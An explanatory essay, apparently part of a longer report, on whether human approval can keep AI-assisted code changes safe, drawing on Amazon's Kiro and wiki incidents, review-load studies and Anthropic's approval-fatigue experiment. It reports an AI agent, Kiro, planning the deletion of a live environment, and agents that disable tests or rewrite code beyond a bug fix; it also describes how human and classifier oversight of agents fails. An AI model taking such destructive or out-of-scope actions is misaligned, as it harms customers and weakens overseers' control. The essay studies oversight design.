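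A rule based on which system a change affects is also easier to enforce, because software can identify the system but can't always detect whether an engineer took advice from an AI tool before typing a command.

### What a senior engineer could have caught

Kiro's plan was the easiest of the three to stop, because deleting a live environment is obviously dangerous. A reviewer would not have had to trace the effects through several programs, as one would have at Cloudflare in November 2025. But the reviewer would have had to see the planned deletion before it ran, and a general request to let Kiro fix a problem would not have revealed it. The reported rule might not have applied either, because it covered only junior and mid-level engineers, and neither account gives the engineer's seniority.

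The wiki incident is harder to judge because Amazon did not publish the advice or the change. A senior engineer who knew the current procedure might have recognised the mistake, but one who checked the same wiki would have found support for it, much as CrowdStrike's validator relied on definitions that contained the error. If an engineer had presented the change as ordinary manual work, a rule for AI-assisted changes would have missed it.

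On 5 March, someone released the change without the approval that was already required. Adding another approver would not have helped unless software blocked changes that skipped the approval process. According to Clare Liguori, AWS's pipelines already blocked unreviewed code this way in 2021.

The reported parts of the 90-day programme mostly apply before release. They may help reviewers catch more faults, but Amazon's own explanation of the wiki incident concerned how much of the shop one change could affect. A limit on that would have reduced the damage even if the engineer, the reviewer and the AI tool had all believed the wiki. The reliability rules that the software checks may include such limits, but NDTV does not list the rules.

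### More reviewers or tighter limits

Supporters of more human review argue that AI tools can't reliably predict how their actions will affect a working business. Wharton's *Governing AI Agents* recommends senior review of AI-assisted changes that affect revenue, legal compliance or customer experience. It treats Amazon's disputed sign-off rule as established fact, but its recommendation does not depend on the rule. The cybersecurity consultant Lukasz Olejnik told Rogelberg that rushing to adopt AI could lead companies to miss safety checks. He objected to "speed for its own sake", not to the tools.

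Reviewers can also notice when an agent does more than it was asked to do. In security guidance for AI coding, AWS warns that an agent told to fix a bug may also rewrite nearby code or disable an unreliable test. It recommends reviewing a specification of what must and must not change before the agent starts, then doing a targeted review of the agent's work. If a specification had ruled out deleting the live environment, a reviewer could easily have checked Kiro's plan against it.

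AWS acknowledges in the same guidance that agents produce work faster than people can review it. Eric Brandwine, a vice-president at Amazon Security, says in The Next Web's *Amazon says human-in-the-loop AI oversight is failing because humans stop paying attention* that people are "not terribly consistent" and that having a person approve an AI system's actions isn't necessarily the gold standard. Amazon sells AI agents, which are less attractive if customers have to approve every step, but staying attentive is hard for any reviewer.

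Others at AWS prefer to restrict what an agent can reach. The engineer Marc Brooker expresses this idea in the title *Agent Safety is a Box* (Brooker, 2026). Deoras, also of AWS, told Fortune (2026) that agents that reason for too long without checking the real system can act on false assumptions about it. His solution is a sandbox, a controlled environment where an agent can try things and fail safely without overwhelming users with decisions.

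A sandbox test might have missed the problem with Kiro's plan, because a small test copy could have worked perfectly after Kiro deleted and rebuilt it. To catch the problem, the test would have had to measure how long the service was unavailable, and the copy would have had to be realistic enough to take as long to rebuild as the live system did.

Permissions offer more direct protection because they can stop an agent from deleting a live environment by mistake. But they were also the safeguard that failed in December, because the engineer's role gave broader access than intended and nobody had corrected it.

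Engineers sometimes have good reason to delete a live environment, so a ban would get in their way. Software could instead block deletions by default and require a second person to approve each exception, showing them the environment's name and the expected interruption. Reviewers would then have fewer decisions to make, and they could understand each one. This safeguard would have worked well for Kiro's plan but helped less in the wiki incident, where the change may have looked routine.

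### The supply of reviewers

More review takes more of reviewers' time, and AI tools increase the number of changes they have to read. In the earlier example of 1,000 changes, reviewers caught seven of the ten faults and missed three. If AI doubles the number of changes and all else stays the same, they miss six, and they would have to catch 85% of faults to bring that back down to three. Adding a second, equally good reviewer who worked independently would bring the number missed below two, but the organisation would then need 4,000 reviews instead of 1,000.

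Quinn pointed out that Amazon had laid off thousands of the people it would need for this work. The company cut 16,000 corporate jobs in January 2026 alone. Engineers told the Financial Times that job cuts had left their units with more urgent incidents each day, though Amazon disputes that the cuts caused the increase in outages. Quinn criticized Amazon for having too few safeguards to keep one person's mistake from causing a wide failure in the wiki incident, which is close to Amazon's own explanation. He did not consider AI coding tools uniquely dangerous or Amazon's outages unusual.

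Amazon had meanwhile encouraged its engineers to use AI more. The Financial Times reported a target for 80% of developers to use it for coding at least once a week. In October 2026 the company published a memo to its engineers that was more cautious about such targets, introduced by Terkowitz (2026) in *An update from Amazon engineering leadership on the role of the developer*. The memo recommends judging engineers by long-term results. It says that counts of AI use, code changes and reviews have so far correlated well with results, but that they are deeply flawed measures and could do harm if managers turned them into targets. A target for reviews would be especially unhelpful for change approval, because engineers could meet it most quickly by reading each change less carefully.

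## How much of an AI-written change a human approver can check

Any rule that people must approve AI-assisted changes, such as the one Amazon denied introducing, works only if approvers can tell good changes from bad ones in the time they have. The same is true of a broader proposal that AI systems should only suggest changes and people should decide which to accept. Its supporters argue that change could then move no faster than people work, so society would still have time to notice its mistakes.

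Several writers have made parts of this argument. Axios' *"Humans in the loop" make AI work, for now* (2025) reports that technology leaders promise there will always be "humans in the loop", but adds that it is still undecided who these people are and what they will do. The essay *Keep humans in the loop* argues that systems made up of people have some protection against outcomes that leave everyone worse off, and that technology will drift away from human welfare if people lose their place in those systems. The blog post *the pace of feedback*, from the software consultancy thoughtbot, makes the point about speed most clearly. It compares a handsaw, whose user can stop as soon as the cut goes crooked, with a circular saw, which cuts too fast for its user to react to every moment.

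### Changes per day and reach per change

The slow pace of human approval protects against harm that builds up over many changes. Suppose an AI tool makes the same mistake in 1,000 changes and people approve ten a day. If someone notices the mistake after ten days, 100 of those changes have gone out. Without the approvals, all 1,000 could have gone out in the first hour.

Approval limits how many changes go out each day, but not how far each one reaches. Cloudflare's firewall team worked at a manageable pace in 2019, yet one approved rule overloaded servers around the world. thoughtbot makes a similar point about circular saws, whose users can't react in time and so have to set up the work beforehand so that a mistake does less damage.

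A person who approves an AI agent's plan may be authorising hundreds of commands, so the amount of change can grow while the number of human decisions stays the same.

Even the daily limit holds only if an organisation lets changes wait for a person to check them. At one company that set out to double its output with AI, many changes went ahead without waiting for that check.

### Twice as many changes per reviewer

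In June 2025 the technology chief of a mid-sized software company told its engineers to double the number of pull requests they completed within a year. A pull request is a proposed change to shared code, which colleagues can review before it is merged into the codebase. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) covers 802 of the company's developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026.

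By the end of the study period, the average active developer was opening 44.3 pull requests a month, 2.09 times as many as in early 2025. The company labelled about 90% of pull requests as AI-written. Because developers chose when to start using AI, He et al. compared each developer's output before and after starting, relative to other developers at the company in the same month. By that measure, AI use multiplied output by about 1.5.

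The number of pull requests grew 3.1 times but the number of reviewers only 1.5 times, so each reviewer had about twice as many to review. Someone who spends two hours a day on reviews has 20 minutes for each if there are six, but only ten if there are 12. The median pull request also grew from 35 changed lines to 61, so in this example the time per line falls from about 34 seconds to ten.

The company turned to automated review. The share of pull requests that an AI tool reviewed rose from about 19% to 84%, while the share that a person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%. The table gives approximate figures for every 100 pull requests in the earlier period.

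| | Before | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| All pull requests | 100 | 310 |
| Human review with a written comment | 39 | 65 |
| Human review without a comment | 50 | 146 |
| No human review | 11 | 99 |

People commented on about two-thirds more pull requests than before, but the number that nobody reviewed grew ninefold. Code could go ahead without human review, so review did not limit the company to the pace of its human reviewers.

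Hurried reviewers may also miss a larger share of faults. If the 1,000 changes in the earlier example doubled to 2,000, and reviewers caught only half of the faults instead of 70%, they would miss ten faults instead of six.

*Plausible Is Not Enough* (Rahman, Alam and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 239 people who review code, and 61% said they required more evidence for AI-written changes. For these changes, 55% said that working through the critical cases themselves would be sufficient evidence, compared with 29% for changes written by people. Working through those cases is slow and would take more of the time that reviewers at He and colleagues' company were losing.

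Reviewers' behavior is less consistent. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites an analysis of 278,790 review conversations, in which AI-written code went through 11.8% more rounds of review than human-written code. It also cites a finding that many AI-generated pull requests receive no review.

*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined public code from 224 organisations that work on AI. People reviewed about 80% of the pull requests that showed no signs of AI use, and the rate was typically about eight percentage points lower for those that did. This gap disappeared when the analysis weighted the results by contributor, so a few prolific people may account for it. Among a group the paper calls "fleet operators", the review rate fell from about 50% in early 2024 to below 30%.

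Some AI-written code never enters a formal review process. In *How Researchers Use and Verify AI Coding Assistants* (2026), scientists described how they had checked such code. Just over half said they had run it, and 2% mentioned review by another person.

### What flat revert rates can and can't show

At the company He and colleagues studied, the share of pull requests that reversed an earlier one fell slightly. If human review had collapsed, that share should have risen, because more faulty code would have got through and engineers would have had to undo it. In the two weeks after an AI-written change, its author was no more likely to open a bug fix in the same code repository than a new feature. The share of pull requests that were merged fell from 91% to 85%, which He and colleagues regard as essentially flat.

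This is evidence against the claim that reviewers were overwhelmed and quality fell. Perhaps the remaining human reviews caught the important faults, or AI reviewers and automated tests compensated for the drop in human review. Human reviewers may also never have caught many of the faults that lead to a reversal, which would weaken the case for human approval.

Revert rates are a very poor measure of rare, severe faults. Suppose one pull request in 20,000 causes a major outage. A company that merges 100,000 a year would expect five such outages. If the outage rate doubled, it would expect ten, which would seriously harm its customers. But if engineers normally revert 1% of changes, the five extra reverts would raise the total only from 1,000 to 1,005.

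A latent defect might not appear in the figures. For example, engineers removed Microsoft's July 2026 defect with a new update instead of an ordinary rollback. As He and colleagues acknowledge, their measures miss defects, incidents and code that becomes harder to maintain.

Google's DORA programme studied many organisations for its *2025 State of AI-assisted Software Development* (2025), partly through a survey in June and July 2025 in which 30% of respondents reported little or no trust in AI-generated code. DORA estimates that, of two otherwise similar people, the one who uses AI more will report less stable software delivery but better organisational performance (quoted in RedMonk, 2025). Google Cloud (2025) argues that more changes lead to instability when a team lacks strong automated tests and fast feedback.

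These associations are self-reported and have the same limits as DORA's earlier surveys. They are compatible with the flat revert rate, because He and colleagues studied a single company with generous AI budgets and many new code repositories. A June 2026 DORA report on the returns from AI, described in @IT's *"Was generative AI a failure?"* (2026), warns that testing and change approval can become bottlenecks when developers produce code much faster.

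Thoughtworks, another consultancy, describes figures from CircleCI, which sells tools for testing and releasing software. Across 28 million automated runs, the success rate on teams' main shared code fell to 70.8%, the lowest in five years. The median team did 15% more work on separate copies of the code but 7% less on the main shared code. These figures are clearer evidence of congestion than of harm, because a failed run often means a test caught a fault before it reached customers.

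### How well people judge AI output

In *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions*, Kaufman and Murali (2026) tested how well programmers judge assertions written by an LLM. An assertion is a line of code that checks whether a program's result has a required property. Some researchers hope that people can review short assertions instead of all the code an AI writes.

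In the experiment, 86 Python programmers read a series of short functions, each with an AI-written assertion, and judged whether the assertion was right. They judged 74% of the correct assertions accurately but only 49% of the incorrect ones, about as well as they would have done by guessing. They were about equally confident in both cases.

One faulty assertion in the paper shows why checking is hard. The function checks whether any two numbers in a list are closer together than a given distance. The assertion is supposed to avoid comparing a number with itself, but it skips every pair of equal values. If the list contains two fives, the function correctly reports a close pair, but the assertion rejects the answer.

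At these rates, if ten of 100 assertions are wrong, programmers accept about 67 of the 90 correct ones and five of the ten wrong ones. Approval therefore lowers the share of wrong assertions only from 10% to about 7%, and programmers also reject about 23 correct ones.

Plain-English explanations did not help programmers overall. With poor explanations, programmers were less accurate than with good ones and more confident than with none. This matters for approval because AI tools usually explain their own changes.

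The experiment tested assertions written by older AI models, not whole changes. Real reviewers can also run the code and ask questions. But participants had about five minutes for each assertion and its short function. For the amount of code, that is not obviously less time than a reviewer has when checking 61 changed lines in ten minutes.

Telling reviewers that AI wrote the code may not help them check it. Rahman and colleagues describe an experiment by Singh and others in which 385 developers decided whether to accept a revision to some code. Labelling the author as human or AI had no clear effect, but developers accepted more incorrect revisions when the code was complex. For *Same Scrutiny, More Time* (2026), researchers tracked reviewers' eyes as they read human-written code, some of it falsely labelled as AI-written. The label led reviewers to spend more time on the code but not to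 examine it differently.

### The habit of saying yes

Coding agents can ask for permission many times in a session, for example before running a command or changing a file. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, about its coding agent, describes "approval fatigue", in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve. Users approve 97% of these requests, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Resilient Cyber's *the human in the loop illusion* reported an earlier figure of 93%.

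Most commands are safe, so a high approval rate doesn't prove that people are careless, as with change advisory boards. To find out how many dangerous commands people catch, Anthropic had a research firm hire 1,053 professional testers, who knew only that they were in a coding study. Partway through each session, the text of one request changed to a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. About 17% refused when it appeared early in a session, compared with about 5% when it appeared after 50 or more requests.

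The testers were not working on their own projects and had little to lose, so they may have been less careful than ordinary users. Anthropic also had a commercial interest in the result, because it was making "auto mode" the default for many customers from 14 August 2026. In this mode, a classifier program judges each action, so the agent can work longer without interrupting anyone. The classifier blocked 89% of the same dangerous commands.

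Anthropic's data from real use are weaker evidence for the same conclusion. Among sessions that its safety systems had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a serious harmful action the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% in auto mode. Another AI model graded the harm, and the two groups of users may have been doing different work.

Many users had already stopped approving each step. A quarter of interactive sessions began with permission checks off, and almost half of active command-line users had set rules that allowed some commands in advance. Requiring more approvals can therefore reduce the number of steps people review, if they respond by turning the requests off.

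### Purpose, refusal and responsibility

Defenders of human approval can reply that an approver has to decide whether a change is worth making, as well as look for faults. An AI tool might write flawless code to collect data that a company has promised not to collect, and a manager could reject the change without reading the code.

The best evidence that people don't approve plans by reflex comes from Anthropic, whose users approved 97% of individual requests but rejected 39% of the plans its agent proposed. Plans come up less often than individual requests, and they are larger decisions that people can compare with what they wanted. Some of the rejections may only have been requests for small improvements, but those users still didn't simply approve what they were shown.

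Approvers can refuse a change because they don't understand it. In the survey by Rahman and colleagues, 44% said they would block an AI-written change if they still had doubts, compared with 19% for a human-written one. Blocking such changes is a sensible response to the weaknesses Kaufman and Murali found, but it helps only when approvers know they are unsure. It also takes time, and a company that has told its engineers to double their output may not welcome the delay.

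Approval also makes someone responsible. About 29% of the reviewers in the survey named unclear ownership as a reason to pause an AI-written change, twice the share who did so for human-written changes. *Evaluating Large Language Models for Code Review* (2025) proposes that a designated person decide, for each change, whether an AI's review is enough or a human must also review it. That person would spend their time deciding which changes need human review, and could decide wrongly, as happened with Rogers' risk ratings.

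The legal scholars Crootof, Kaminski and Price point out in *Humans in the Loop* (2023) that regulators may want a person in an automated process for many reasons, and should choose among them deliberately. What the person needs depends on the reason. Someone who judges a change's purpose needs a clear description of the change, and someone who looks for faults needs time and expertise. Someone who takes responsibility needs enough evidence to justify the decision and the authority to refuse. An approver with ten minutes and a monthly target may be easy to blame afterwards, but having someone to blame does little to make the change safer.

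### AI reviewers and shared blind spots

AI reviewers don't tire, and they are improving quickly. *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) tested them on real pull requests that each contained a known bug. Given 1,000 public examples, the best AI reviewer identified the bug in one of its top five comments 71.9% of the time. The best result from a model five months older was 47.7%.

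The figure was 64.2% for bugs that people had found only after the code was merged. The original reviewers had missed these bugs or never looked for them, so AI and human reviewers don't share all the same weaknesses. But the test includes only bugs that someone eventually found, and some of the public code may have been in the models' training data.

The AI reviewers' scores fell by up to 25.5% on private code from one large company, where reviewers more often needed to know about other parts of the system. The AI reviewers also did worse on large changes and on bugs that required reasoning beyond the edited lines. Most of the cloud outages of 2025 involved bugs of that second kind.

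*The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026) reports a smaller set of experiments that planted one bug in each of a handful of functions. Some bugs broke an industry rule that the code didn't mention. In one, the code treated aircraft maintenance as due only after a plane had passed its limits on both hours and flight cycles, when passing either should have been enough. Detection rates ranged from 0% to 100%, depending on the model and how much outside knowledge the bug required. A second AI reviewer helps little if neither reviewer knows the rule, but a written specification can give it to both.

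The risk is greater when AI also writes the tests and the description of the change. The same misunderstanding of the task can then appear in the change, the tests and the description, so they seem to confirm one another, as CrowdStrike's definitions and validator did. The review article *Vibe Coding* (2026) reports that AI-written tests can look adequate but detect fewer faults than human-written ones, though the article relies partly on reports from companies that sell checking tools. Yang and colleagues saw AI reviewers accept misleading descriptions and code comments.

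People and AI tools can miss the same things. In Anthropic's experiment, the classifier allowed 116 dangerous commands, and the testers stopped only six of them. Requiring both to approve each command would have raised the share of dangerous commands blocked from 89.0% with the classifier alone to 89.6%.

A human reviewer adds more to an AI review by examining the change independently. Suppose an AI reviewer catches 72% of faults and a person working alone catches half. If their mistakes are unrelated, together they miss 14%. If the person only checks the AI's comments, the two together still miss 28%. Yang and colleagues cite a controlled study suggesting that this is a real risk. AI-generated reviews drew expert developers' attention to minor problems, and the developers found more of those but no more of the serious ones, and saved no time. Reading the change before the AI's comments should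 preserve more of a reviewer's independence, but it takes time that someone with twice as many changes to review may not have.
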